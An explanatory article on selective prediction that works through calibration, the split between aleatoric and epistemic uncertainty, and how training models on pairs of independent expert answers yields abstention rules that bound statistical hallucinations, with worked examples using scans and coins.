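# Learning when to abstain from pairs of expert answers

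## What does a model's confidence score leave out?

In machine learning, abstention means declining to make a prediction or passing the case to someone else. A program that reads X-rays might answer on most scans and leave the rest to a radiologist. Researchers have studied the idea since at least 1970, according to *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues.

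Most systems decide when to abstain based on the probability the model assigns to its best answer. That probability can be low because the experts the model imitates disagree, or because the model has not learned what they would say. These causes call for different responses, but the probability alone does not show which one is present. Since 2024, a small group of researchers has tried to distinguish them by training models on two independent expert answers to each question instead of the usual one.

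### Answering some of the time

An abstaining model consists of a predictor and a rule for when to use it. The rule usually computes a score for each input, and the model abstains if the score is below a threshold. The most common choice is a confidence score, which is computed from the model's own predicted probabilities, such as the probability of its top answer. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to software that identifies molecules from mass spectra. In that application, a rejected identification stays on file as a lower-confidence candidate that an expert can check by hand.

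Coverage and selective risk describe how such a system performs. Coverage is the share of inputs the model answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those inputs. A stricter confidence threshold lowers coverage and, if the confidence score is good, also lowers selective risk. The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold.

Ten made-up predictions are enough to plot a few points on a curve. The model's top answer counts as right if it matches a doctor's label.

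| Scan | Confidence in top answer | Right? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | yes |
| 2 | 0.95 | yes |
| 3 | 0.91 | yes |
| 4 | 0.88 | no |
| 5 | 0.84 | yes |
| 6 | 0.77 | yes |
| 7 | 0.70 | yes |
| 8 | 0.62 | no |
| 9 | 0.55 | yes |
| 10 | 0.51 | no |

With the threshold at 0.80, the model answers on scans 1 to 5 and gets scan 4 wrong. Coverage is 5/10, or 50%, and selective risk is 1/5, or 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 adds scans 6, 7 and 8, so coverage rises to 80% and selective risk to 2/8, or 25%. A model that never abstained would get 30% of the scans wrong. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives a method for choosing the threshold. The user sets a tolerable error rate, and the method uses labelled data to find a threshold that keeps selective risk below that rate with high probability while letting the model answer as often as possible.

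*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares the curve with the best possible one. That curve comes from a perfect score, which ranks every right answer above every wrong answer. The model in the table gets seven scans right, so a perfect score would allow 70% coverage with no errors and 80% coverage with one error in eight (12.5%). The actual error rate at 80% coverage is twice that, because scan 4 ranks near the top although the model got it wrong.

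Only the order of the scores matters here. Squaring every score in the table would leave the curve unchanged if the thresholds were squared too. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that the standard corrections for over- or underconfidence do little for abstention, because they mostly stretch or squeeze the scores without reordering them. Their perfect ranking assumes that every error is avoidable, which is false wherever the experts disagree.

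### Calibration and the groups behind it

Suppose many doctors look at the same scan and each decides whether the bone needs a cast. The true answer distribution, written p(y|x), is the probability that an expert would give each answer y to a particular input x. It describes the experts' opinions, so if nine in ten doctors would order a cast, p(cast|x) is 0.9 whether or not a cast would help. Nobody observes this distribution directly. An ordinary training set contains one doctor's label for each scan, which is a single draw from the distribution.

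A model gives the same prediction to all the scans it does not tell apart, and these scans form a group. In *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) point out that the scans in a group may really be alike, or the model may not have learned enough to distinguish them.

A model is calibrated if, within each group, the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. Of all the scans to which it gives a 70% chance of "cast", doctors should label about 70% that way. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, write the condition in terms of the true answer distribution:

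predicted probability of y for x = average of p(y|x′) over all inputs x′ in the group of x

The condition constrains only an average. A model that ignored the scan and always predicted the overall rate of casts would satisfy it perfectly, because all the scans would fall into one group.

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) give a medical example in *Beyond calibration*. A calibrated classifier assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a set of people, and 60% of them have cancer. But the set could consist of two equally large subgroups, one in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do. The 0.6 would then be wrong for every person, even though it is correct on average. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also show that a classifier can be calibrated, reach the best possible accuracy, and still give probabilities far from the true ones, as long as each estimate falls on the same side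 of the decision threshold as the true probability.

### Two groups of scans with the same score

Ahdritz and colleagues use two scenarios to isolate the difficulty. A model gives each scan in a group a 50% probability of "cast".

In case A, each scan in the group is ambiguous. If many doctors saw the same scan, half would order a cast.

In case B, every scan in the group shows clearly whether the patient needs a cast. Half of the patients need one, and every doctor would order casts for exactly those patients. The model cannot tell the two halves apart.

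In both cases, half of the labels in the group are "cast", so the model's 50% prediction matches the observed frequency and the model is calibrated. Its confidence score is 0.5 in both, the lowest possible with two answers. If it has to pick an answer, it will be wrong half the time in either case. Any confidence threshold will accept both groups or reject both.

The same confidence score can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variation in the experts' answers that remains even for someone who knows the true distribution of answers for the input. Epistemic uncertainty is the model's lack of knowledge of that distribution. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be at fifty-fifty on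 both, but a dictionary would resolve only the question about the word.

A little algebra shows how the two kinds add up. Let q be the true probability of "cast" for one scan and m the average of q over the group, which is also what a calibrated model predicts. Code "cast" as 1 and "no cast" as 0. The expected squared error of the prediction is then m(1 − m), and it splits exactly:

m(1 − m) = average of q(1 − q) + average of (q − m)²

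The first term on the right is aleatoric and measures how much the doctors vary on each scan. The second is epistemic and measures how far the scans' true probabilities lie from the model's prediction. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call it the grouping loss. The total is 0.25 in both cases. In case A, the scans are ambiguous and q is always 0.5, so the total comes entirely from the first term. In case B, the scans are clear and q is either 0 or 1, so it comes entirely from the second.

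Most real groups fall somewhere in between. In the cancer example, where half the group is at 100% and half is at 20%, the total of 0.24 is made up of 0.08 aleatoric and 0.16 epistemic. Someone who saw only the total could not work out the two parts.

A low probability is even harder to interpret when the answer is free text. Johnson and colleagues imagine asking a language model about digit 5641 of π. The model may give the reply "That is 7" a low probability because it hasn't learned the digit, or because it has learned it but there are dozens of other good ways to phrase the answer.

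Many authors instead define epistemic uncertainty as whatever more data would remove. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes how those who start from this definition disagree about the errors of a model too simple for its task. Some count these errors as aleatoric because no amount of data would remove them from that model, while others do not because a better model would remove them. *JUCAL* (2026) offers a cleaner test, which also fits the work on paired answers. Under this test, anyone who knew p(y|x) exactly would have no epistemic uncertainty about x, even if several answers had a positive probability. The errors of an overly simple model are therefore epistemic by this test.

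### What each case calls for

The source of the uncertainty matters when an agent can refuse, wait or gather more information. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that it may not matter to an agent that has to decide immediately.

For an ambiguous scan (case A), the model already has the best available answer, which is that doctors split evenly on the image. This is true of every scan in the group. Referring the scan to another doctor would add one more opinion from the same even split. A hospital may still want a human to make the final choice, but it should not expect the referral to settle what doctors in general would say.

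In case B, the same hedged statement would be false for every scan in the group, because the doctors all agree on each one, so the model should abstain. Any specialist could resolve the case at a glance, and further training might teach the model to distinguish the two halves of the group.

Further training does not always help, though. Hendrickx and colleagues note that more examples will not fix a model that is too simple to capture the pattern. (Their survey groups this problem with genuine ambiguity as "ambiguity rejection", which suits a system that only has to decide whether to answer.) Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the problem can also lie in the data. In his example, all the training inputs come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips. In another region, a hidden bit determines every label. One example from that second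 region is enough to learn the bit, but a million more from the first would provide no information about it. A hospital in the position of case B may therefore need a different view of the bone, or scans from patients missing from its dataset, before more labels help.

All of this requires knowing which case applies, and ordinary training data is not enough to determine that. Ahdritz and colleagues suppose that the group is large, that no scan appears twice, and that each comes with one doctor's label. The labels are then half "cast" and half "no cast", in no order the model can detect, whether the scans are ambiguous or are clear but the model cannot tell them apart. Collecting ten times as many scans only adds more labels of the same kind. The training loss cannot separate the two cases either, because a loss of 0.25 is the best achievable for ambiguous scans and very poor for clear ones,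 and nobody knows in advance which kind they have.

A better model might find a feature that splits the group, which would prove that at least part of the uncertainty was epistemic, but failure to find one proves little. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use this asymmetry to get a lower bound on the grouping loss by dividing a group into regions and comparing the regions' average labels. To answer with assurance, a model would need an upper bound, which is much harder to get from such data.

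Another common approach trains several models and treats their disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. In case B, if none of the models can separate the clear positives from the clear negatives, they all predict 50%. Their disagreement is zero, so the measured uncertainty is zero too, as it would be for ambiguous scans. Young proves more generally that consistent training drives the disagreement to zero while the epistemic uncertainty does not change. Johnson and colleagues observed this on a synthetic problem whose finest variations the models failed to fit. With plenty of training data, an ensemble converged to a confident and incorrect solution.

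Without assumptions about the true answer distribution, we cannot in general use a dataset with one answer per input to measure how close a model is to that distribution. Johnson and colleagues, and later Ahdritz and colleagues, propose asking a second expert about the same scan so that a model can distinguish case A from case B.

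## How can a second expert answer reveal what a model does not know?

Suppose a hospital collects a second label for every scan, from a doctor who has not seen the first label. A single pair of labels reveals little about its scan. If both doctors order a cast, the scan may be clear, or it may be ambiguous and the doctors happened to agree. But over a large group of scans, the pairs differ between cases A and B.

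As before, 1 means "cast" and 0 means "no cast". In case A, the second label is a coin flip independent of the first, so 00, 01, 10 and 11 each make up a quarter of the pairs. In case B, the doctors always agree, so half the pairs are 00 and half are 11. The table adds a mixed group with the same proportions as the cancer example. For half of the scans in this group, every doctor would order a cast, and for the other half, one doctor in five would.

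| Group | "Cast" labels | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ambiguous scans | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| B: clear scans the model cannot tell apart | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Mixed | 60% | 32% | 8% | 8% | 52% |

Both labels in a pair must belong to the same scan. If the hospital paired labels from different scans in case B, it would get all four combinations equally often, just as in case A. So it can distinguish the two cases with two labels on each of 500 scans, but not with one label on each of 1,000 scans.

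### What single labels cannot establish

Two sets of theorems show how little single labels can do here. The first concerns confidence intervals. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) considers procedures that use a set of labelled inputs to compute, for a new input, an interval meant to contain the true probability that its label is 1. The interval must contain that probability at least, say, 90% of the time, whatever distribution the data came from. This requirement is fairly weak, because the 90% is an average over new inputs and the procedure may fail badly on some of them.

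Barber proves that any such interval must also contain the label itself at least 90% of the time. Because the label is 0 or 1, the interval must reach one end of the scale on most inputs, even if the true probability is 0.5 everywhere. In that case, its average length is at least 0.9. Barber's construction for matching this bound returns the whole range from 0 to 1 nine times in ten and an empty set otherwise. If the true probabilities lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, the bound is still at least 0.75. The bound does not depend on the number of training examples.

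To see why, suppose someone turned case A into case B by replacing every ambiguous scan with a clear one and picking at random the answer both doctors give. No one could detect the swap from single labels, so a procedure that is valid in both cases has to return intervals that usually contain 0.5 and also usually contain the hidden 0 or 1.

The theorem applies when no individual input has a positive probability of turning up, so the same scan practically never appears twice. A procedure can still return a short interval if it assumes that similar-looking scans have similar true probabilities and pools their labels, but the guarantee is lost if the assumption is wrong. A second label on each scan removes the obstacle without such an assumption, because perfect agreement between the doctors would now reveal the swap. Johnson and colleagues interpret the difference in terms of moments. One label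 per input can identify only the average of the true probabilities, and adding a second makes it possible to identify their variance too.

The other set of theorems concerns models trained to report their uncertainty. Such a model outputs a distribution over the possible values of the probability of "cast", rather than a single value. The distribution should be narrow if the model has determined the probability precisely and wide if it has not. The training data still consists of single labels, so the loss has to compare a distribution with a 0 or a 1. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, examine a popular method, which averages an ordinary loss over the distribution.

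The squared error shows what goes wrong. Let θ be a value drawn from the reported distribution, which has mean m and variance s², and let y be the observed label. Then

average of (θ − y)² = (m − y)² + s²

whichever label turns up. Reporting any width adds s² to the loss and gains nothing, so the model does best by reporting none. If a coin has landed heads seven times in ten, the lowest loss goes to complete certainty that its bias is exactly 0.7. After 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses the best report is the same, although the evidence is far stronger. Bengs and colleagues prove that this happens with any convex loss, a class that includes the logarithmic loss used to train most classifiers.

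A common repair adds a penalty for departing from a uniform distribution. Bengs and colleagues prove that the repaired loss still fails if the penalty's weight is too small, because complete certainty remains the best report. It also fails if the weight is too large, because the report does not converge to the truth even with unlimited data. They concede that some weights in between might fall outside both proofs.

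Their simulations with coin tosses suggest that those weights would not help much. They measured the width of the report by its entropy, which was 0 for complete certainty and 9.967 for a uniform distribution. With a weight of 0.00001, the entropy was 0 after only ten tosses. With a weight of 0.1, it fell from about 7.4 after ten tosses to 1.6 after 100,000. But the entropy also depended heavily on the weight. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, it was 6.5 with a weight of 0.1 and 8.2 with a weight of 1. Someone has to choose the weight, and the data does not indicate which weight gives a faithful report. Johnson and colleagues also cite a 2023 sequel by the same three authors, *On second-order scoring rules for epistemic uncertainty quantification*, as further proof that many such losses do not reward faithful reports.

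Bengs and colleagues attribute the problem to missing feedback. Labels are draws from the true answer distribution, so they can correct a model's estimate of it. But the true probability for any one scan is a fixed number, so nothing in the data is a draw from the distribution that describes the model's beliefs about that scan. Pair prediction avoids this problem by estimating how much the true probability varies among the scans the model does not tell apart. That variation is a property of the scans and the doctors, and paired labels provide evidence of it.

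### The student who peeks

Johnson and colleagues compare their method to cheating on an exam. A student who does not know an answer can improve a guess by looking at someone else's paper. In their method, a model predicts one expert's answer, then sees that answer and predicts a second expert's. They call it "cheating" when the first answer changes the second prediction.

A model that already has the true answer distribution can't improve its prediction of the second expert's answer by cheating (looking at the first), because the experts answer independently. This holds even if the experts often disagree. In case A, the chance that the second doctor orders a cast is 50% whether or not the model has seen the first doctor's answer.

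In case B, a first "cast" raises the chance of a second from 50% to 100%, because it shows which half of the group the scan belongs to, something the model could not work out from the image. The mixed group falls in between. A first "cast" is five times as likely from a scan for which every doctor would order a cast as from one for which only one in five would. It therefore raises the probability that the scan is of the unanimous kind from 1/2 to 5/6, and the chance of a second "cast" from 60% to about 87%.

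To turn the amount of cheating into a measurement, Johnson and colleagues extend the definition of calibration: besides the group average, the model must report how much the true answer distributions vary within the group. For each input x, a second-order calibrated model gives

- a predicted probability for each answer y, equal to the average of p(y|x′) over all inputs x′ in the group of x;
- a covariance for each pair of answers y and y′, equal to the covariance of p(y|x′) and p(y′|x′) over the same group.

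When y and y′ are the same answer, the covariance is a variance, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the true one. For two different answers, it measures how their gaps vary together. If a model cannot distinguish pictures that everyone calls a cat from pictures that everyone calls a dog, the covariance between "cat" and "dog" is negative, because a picture more likely to be called one is less likely to be called the other. "Second-order" refers to these variances and covariances. The model does not have to output a full distribution over distributions, as the models studied by Bengs and colleagues do.

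A second-order calibrated model can be a poor predictor. For example, a model that always predicts the overall rate of casts is second-order calibrated if it also correctly estimates how much the true probability of a cast varies from scan to scan.

### Why predicting pairs is enough

The true probabilities never appear in the data, so a model cannot learn their variance by comparing its reports with the right answers. Johnson and colleagues show that it can learn to predict pairs of labels instead. A pair predictor outputs a joint probability for every possible pair of answers to x. From these probabilities one can compute the pair covariance:

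pair covariance of y and y′ = P(first answer is y and second is y′) − P(first answer is y) × P(second answer is y′)

The subtracted product is the probability the model would assign to the pair if it treated the two answers as independent. If the model does not cheat, the difference is zero for every pair of answers.

The paper's central result, Theorem 3.2, is that if a pair predictor is calibrated in the ordinary sense, its probabilities for a single answer, together with its pair covariances, are second-order calibrated. Conversely, each second-order calibrated model corresponds to exactly one calibrated pair predictor.

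The proof is short when there are only two possible answers. As before, q is the true probability of "cast" for one scan, and m is the average of q over the group.

1. Given the scan, the doctors answer independently, so the probability that both order a cast is q². The probability that only the first does is q(1 − q).
2. A calibrated pair predictor assigns each pair its average probability over the group. Therefore P(1,1) is the average of q², and P(1,0) is the average of q(1 − q).
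3. The predicted probability that the first doctor orders a cast is P(1,1) + P(1,0). This is the average of q² + q(1 − q), which is the average of q, or m. The same holds for the second doctor.
4. The pair covariance is then P(1,1) − m², which is the average of q² minus m². By the usual formula for a variance, this equals the average of (q − m)².

The last expression is the epistemic part of the total uncertainty m(1 − m), and P(1,0) is the aleatoric part. For the mixed group, we can use the table of pairs to calculate an aleatoric part of 0.08 and an epistemic part of 0.52 − 0.6² = 0.16. The cancer example gave the same values, but computing them there required knowing the two hidden subgroups.

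Conversely, m and the variance v determine all four entries: P(1,1) is m² + v, P(0,0) is (1 − m)² + v, and P(1,0) and P(0,1) are both m(1 − m) − v. With more than two possible answers, the same argument works with p(y|x) × p(y′|x) in place of q².

The proof uses independence in the first step and calibration in the second. It needs no assumptions about how the true probabilities change from one scan to another or whether the model is flexible enough to represent them, whereas ensembles and Bayesian methods need such assumptions.

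Johnson and colleagues compare the independence requirement to random assignment in a clinical trial. If a hospital picks two doctors at random and asks them separately, their answers meet the requirement because of how the hospital collected them, so nobody has to assume independence. If the hospital can't control who answers, the requirement may fail.

The first step also determines what counts as something the model does not know. The "input" in the theorem is whatever information makes the two answers independent, which may be more than the model receives. Suppose both doctors read the patient's notes while the model sees only the image. Anything in the notes that sways both doctors will make their labels agree more often, so the pair covariance includes its effect as epistemic uncertainty. A quirk of one doctor's judgement does not help to predict what another doctor will write, so it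 counts as aleatoric. Johnson and colleagues consider this a strength of the method because the choice of experts determines which knowledge the model has to match, without anyone having to specify it in advance.

### Two coins

Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads with probability 0.9 and one that lands heads with probability 0.1. The model cannot distinguish them, so it predicts heads with probability 0.5 for every coin. This prediction is calibrated, but it differs from each coin's true probability by 0.4.

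Now someone draws a coin and tosses it twice. The probability of two heads is 0.9² = 0.81 for the first kind and 0.1² = 0.01 for the second. The average is 0.41. Two tails also have probability 0.41, which leaves 0.09 for heads then tails and 0.09 for tails then heads. A calibrated pair predictor gives these four numbers, and its pair covariance for heads is

0.41 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16

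This covariance equals 0.4², the squared gap between the prediction and the truth. The cheating also shows in the model's predictions, where the probability of a second head rises from 0.5 to 0.41/0.5 = 0.82 after one head. If the bag held only fair coins, two heads would have probability 0.25, the covariance would be zero, and the prediction would stay at 0.5.

In this bag every coin is equally far from the prediction, so the variance gives the correct squared gap for each one. Usually the variance gives only the average squared gap across the coins. In another bag, 36% of the coins could be fair, 32% always land heads and 32% always land tails. The probability of two heads is again 0.36 × 0.25 + 0.32 = 0.41, so the pair covariance is still 0.16, but the squared gap is now zero for the fair coins and 0.25 for the others. A pair predictor that cannot distinguish the coins reports the same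 four probabilities for both bags. These give the correct average squared gap, but they don't show whether the error is spread evenly or concentrated in some of the coins. Telling the bags apart would take more than two tosses per coin.

### Training a pair predictor

The training set consists of triples (x, y₁, y₂), each holding an input and two expert answers. Johnson and colleagues train the model with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers and language models. For each triple, the loss is

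−log P(y₁, y₂ | x)

where P is the joint probability the model gives to the pair that actually occurred. On average this loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. If the model cannot distinguish the inputs in a group, the best it can do is to predict how often each pair occurs in the group, and that is the calibrated prediction the theorem needs.

Pair prediction avoids the trap that Bengs and colleagues describe because its loss scores only a forecast of two labels, both of which are in the data. The uncertainty is calculated from that forecast by subtraction and is never scored directly. The table uses the coins to show how the incentives work, giving the average loss per pair of tosses, calculated with natural logarithms.

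| Prediction | Bag of 0.9 and 0.1 coins | Bag of fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 for each of the four pairs | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| 0.41 for each matching pair, 0.09 for each mixed pair | 1.165 | 1.650 |
| Independent tosses with the correct bias of each coin | 0.650 | 1.386 |

Cheating lowers the loss on the biased coins and raises it on the fair ones, so it helps the model only where the model lacks information. Learning to recognize each coin lowers the loss further. But with single tosses, a model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.693 in either bag.

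A good incentive does not guarantee a calibrated model. Johnson and colleagues expect second-order calibration to emerge only with enough capacity and training data, and the model must be calibrated on pairs of answers, which are more numerous than single answers. Calibrating the predictions before and after the peek separately is not enough, because the method compares the two.

The form of the output depends on how many answers are possible. For two answers, Johnson and colleagues recommend that the network produce two numbers between 0 and 1, the probability μ of "cast" and the correlation ρ between the two labels. The predictions are then the same as if the second label copied the first with probability ρ and were otherwise drawn independently. The variance is ρμ(1 − μ), which can never be negative. ρ is 0 in case A, 1 in case B, and 0.64 for the bag of 0.9 and 0.1 coins.

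For a moderate number of classes, the network outputs a square table with one cell for every pair of answers, so ten classes give 100 cells. A softmax, the standard function for turning a network's raw scores into probabilities, makes every cell positive and makes the cells sum to 1. The table must also be symmetric, because it makes no difference which expert the hospital labels as the first. Johnson and colleagues ensure this by giving mirrored cells the same raw score, which leaves 55 separate scores for ten classes.

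A calibrated table is also positive semidefinite, which is harder to build in. This means that the table is symmetric and that, whatever positive or negative scores we assign to the answers, the expected product of the two experts' scores is never negative. Equivalently, the table has no negative eigenvalues. The property holds because the two experts' scores for one scan are independent and have the same mean, so their expected product is that mean squared. This can't be negative, and neither can its average over a group of scans.

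The following table for two answers fails:

| | Second: cast | Second: no cast |
|---|---|---|
| First: cast | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| First: no cast | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The table is symmetric and its cells add up to 1, but it predicts that the doctors will disagree 80% of the time. Two independent doctors with the same answer probabilities can disagree at most half the time on a yes-or-no question, so no group of scans could produce these pairs. The implied variance is 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15, which is impossible, and the table's eigenvalues are 0.5 and −0.3.

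Johnson and colleagues know of no simple output layer that rules out such tables while keeping the cells valid probabilities. They saw negative variances when a model overfitted a small dataset. To discourage them, they add a penalty to the loss, proportional to the sum of the squares of the negative eigenvalues. For the table above, that sum is 0.09. A calibrated table has no negative eigenvalues, so its penalty is zero and the best solution does not change. By contrast, the weight of the penalty that Bengs and colleagues criticize determines the reported uncertainty at the best solution.

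For text, a table is out of the question because the possible answers are too numerous to list. The model instead reads the question and the first answer, followed by the second, as one long sequence. It learns to predict each piece of text from what came before, as language models ordinarily do. The joint probability is then a product:

P(y₁, y₂ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x)

The second factor is the model's prediction of the second answer after it peeks at the first. Peeking can help even when the two answers use different words. If the model has not learned digit 5641 of π and the first answer is "That is 7", it predicts that the second is more likely to be "It's an odd number". The first answer's style, such as whether it starts with "Sure", need not affect the prediction, because the two experts choose their wording independently.

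Johnson and colleagues found that padding answers to a fixed length helped. Without padding, the second answer starts at a different position each time, which can make it harder to predict than the first for reasons unrelated to what the model knows. They did not enforce symmetry or positive semidefiniteness for text and left that to future work.

The second expert is needed only during training. On a new scan or question, the trained model computes the pair probabilities itself. A user can measure the cheating by giving the model one of its own guesses as if it were an expert's answer and seeing how far the prediction moves. A rule for abstaining can then use this measurement.

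### Precursors

Earlier researchers had also used repeated answers or shown a model the answer, and Johnson and colleagues describe how their approach differs. For problems where the answer is a real number, *DEUP* (Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) trains a model to predict the squared difference between two answers to the same input, which on average is twice the variance of the answers. It uses this estimate of aleatoric uncertainty to work out the epistemic part. Narimatsu and colleagues (2023) used agreement between annotators to measure aleatoric uncertainty in classification, but for a whole population instead of for each input. The method most similar to the peeking student is *Zigzag* (Durasov and colleagues, 2022), which trains a model to predict an output both with and without the correct output as an additional input, and measures uncertainty by how much the prediction changes. It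 assumes that each input has one correct output, so it doesn't allow for experts who legitimately disagree, and it relies on how the network tends to behave instead of on calibration. Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) also argued for judging models by joint predictions, but of the answers to a series of different inputs, which show how well a model would learn from new data. Osband and colleagues still trained their own models on single answers, and their guarantee depends on the data having a known form.

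## How does the pair signal become a decision to abstain?

To use a trained pair predictor on a new input x, the user takes an answer y that the model proposes and scores it twice. Johnson and colleagues call this self-cheating. It produces two numbers:

- p₁ is the probability the model gives to y before it has seen any answer.
- p₂ is the probability it gives to y as the second expert's answer after it has seen y as the first.

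For a classifier, p₁ and p₂ come from the table of pair probabilities. p₁ is the total of the row for y, and p₂ is the cell where both experts answer y, divided by that total. For a language model, the user writes the answer twice after the question and adds up the log-probabilities of each copy separately. Self-cheating needs only the answer under consideration. Some other methods draw many answers to the same question and count how many agree in meaning, so they also need a way to tell whether two sentences mean the same thing.

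### Two ways to compare the scores

Johnson and colleagues combine the two scores in two ways. The cheat-corrected variance is

V = p₁ × (p₂ − p₁)

and the cheat-corrected confidence is

C = p₁ / p₂

with C set to 0 if p₁ is 0. The product p₁p₂ is the probability that both experts answer y, so V is the pair covariance of y with itself, or the average squared gap if the model is calibrated.

C contains the same information on a relative scale. Since p₁p₂ = p₁² + V, it can also be written as

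C = p₁² / (p₁² + V)

For a calibrated model, V is never negative, so C always lies between 0 and 1. C equals 1 only if V is zero, which means the model assigns y its true probability. C approaches 0 as V grows large compared with p₁².

The following table gives both quantities for the earlier examples.

| Group | Answer y | p₁ | p₂ | V | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ambiguous scans | cast | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
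| B: clear scans the model cannot tell apart | cast | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Mixed | cast | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Mixed | no cast | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Bag of 0.9 and 0.1 coins | heads | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.61 |

The confidence score p₁ is the same in cases A and B, but V and C differ. In the mixed group, V is the same for both answers because, with only two answers, any error in one probability means an equal and opposite error in the other. C is lower for "no cast" because a typical gap of 0.4 is larger relative to a prediction of 0.4 than to one of 0.6.

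### An interval for the true probability

If the pair predictor is calibrated, the true probability of y within each group has mean p₁ and variance V. Chebyshev's inequality then uses V to limit how often the true probability can be far from p₁.

The argument is short. Choose a failure rate β, such as 0.05, and call a gap large if its square is at least V/β. If a share s of the inputs has large gaps, those inputs alone contribute at least s × V/β to the average squared gap. But the average squared gap is V, so s can't exceed β. This gives Theorem 4.2 of Johnson and colleagues:

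probability that |p₁ − p(y|x)| ≥ √(V/β) is at most β

For example, suppose a calibrated model predicts heads with probability 0.5 for some coins and outputs a V of 0.0001. With β at 0.05, √(V/β) is about 0.045, so at least 95% of those coins land heads between 45.5% and 54.5% of the time.

The interval is only useful if V is small. For the bag of 0.9 and 0.1 coins, V is 0.16 and the square root is about 1.8, so the interval covers every possible probability. To estimate the true probability to within 0.1 for 95% of inputs, V has to be 0.0005 or less. The interval is wide because the inequality holds however the true probabilities vary within the group. Someone who needs accurate probabilities, for instance to weigh putting on a cast against the risk of missing a fracture, could abstain whenever the interval is too wide to settle the decision.

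An interval of this kind helps little with free text, because every sentence has a small probability and so the gap between the predicted and true probabilities is small too. Asking whether an expert would ever give the answer is more useful.

### A bound on answers no expert would give

Johnson and colleagues define a statistical hallucination as a response that has probability zero under the true answer distribution. The definition covers false statements, unsafe actions and mathematical errors only if no expert would produce them, so it excludes false statements that some experts make.

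Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, limits how often a quantity falls far below its mean. If the variance is V, the quantity lies λ or more below its mean with probability at most V/(V + λ²). The true probability of y has mean p₁ and can't be negative, so it is zero exactly when it lies p₁ below its mean. Setting λ to p₁ gives

probability that p(y|x) = 0 is at most V / (V + p₁²) = 1 − C

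The equality follows from the definitions, because V + p₁² is p₁p₂ and V is p₁(p₂ − p₁).

The same bound also follows from what the peek reveals. Suppose that on a share h of the inputs in a group, no expert would answer y. On the other inputs, the true probability of y must then average p₁/(1 − h). If an expert has just answered y, the input must be one of these, so the chance that a second expert also answers y is at least p₁/(1 − h). This chance is p₂, so p₂ ≥ p₁/(1 − h), which rearranges to h ≤ 1 − p₁/p₂, or h ≤ 1 − C.

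In case B, 1 − C for "cast" is 0.5, which equals the share of scans for which no doctor would order a cast, so the bound is exact. It is also exact for "no cast" in the mixed group, where the true probability is zero for half of the scans and 0.8 for the other half. In general, the bound is exact when the true probability takes only one value besides zero.

Theorem 4.5 extends the bound to a whole system that answers some questions and declines others. The share of statistical hallucinations among the answers it gives is at most the average of 1 − C over those answers.

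Both theorems require the decoder, which picks an answer and decides whether to give it, to depend on the input only through the model's pair predictions. The decoder may also make its own random choices. It can therefore generate text in the usual ways, such as sampling from the model's probabilities, sampling only from the most likely words, or using beam search, which extends several promising partial answers at once. It can also use C.

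The condition matters because the bound averages over a group, and a decoder with other information could answer only for the cases in the group where the answer is wrong. In case B, a program with access to the patients' charts could answer "cast" only for patients who don't need one. Every answer would then be a statistical hallucination, even though C is 0.5. A hospital could break the condition less deliberately by letting the model answer only for patients over seventy, if the model's predictions ignore age. The older patients in a group might differ from the rest, in which case the group's average would not describe them.

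### Three rules for answering

Johnson and colleagues propose three rules. In each, the user sets a tolerance β for statistical hallucinations.

- **Filtering.** Generate one answer by any permitted method. Give it unless 1 − C is above β, and otherwise abstain.
- **Resampling.** Draw answers from the model until one has 1 − C below β, and give that one.
- **Search.** Among all answers with 1 − C below β, give the one with the highest p₁. If there are none, abstain.

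If the predictor is calibrated, statistical hallucinations make up at most a fraction β of each rule's answers, because 1 − C is at most β for every answer the rule gives.

At a tolerance of 5%, filtering treats cases A and B differently, which no confidence threshold could do. For the ambiguous scans, both answers have a C of 1, so the model always answers. For the clear scans it can't tell apart, both answers have a C of 0.5, so it always abstains.

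The answers in case A still disagree with a randomly chosen doctor half the time, so selective risk on those scans is 50% when measured against single labels. Abstaining on them would lower the overall risk. A user who wants to minimize mismatches with one doctor's label should therefore not expect C to replace the confidence score. The rules control a different error, which is giving an answer that no doctor would give.

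The rules behave differently on the mixed group. At a tolerance of 40%, "cast" passes with a 1 − C of 0.31, and "no cast" fails with a 1 − C of 0.5. Filtering draws "cast" 60% of the time and abstains otherwise, so its coverage is 60%. Resampling and search answer "cast" every time. At a tolerance of 5%, neither answer passes, so filtering and search abstain. Resampling never stops, so in practice it needs a limit on attempts.

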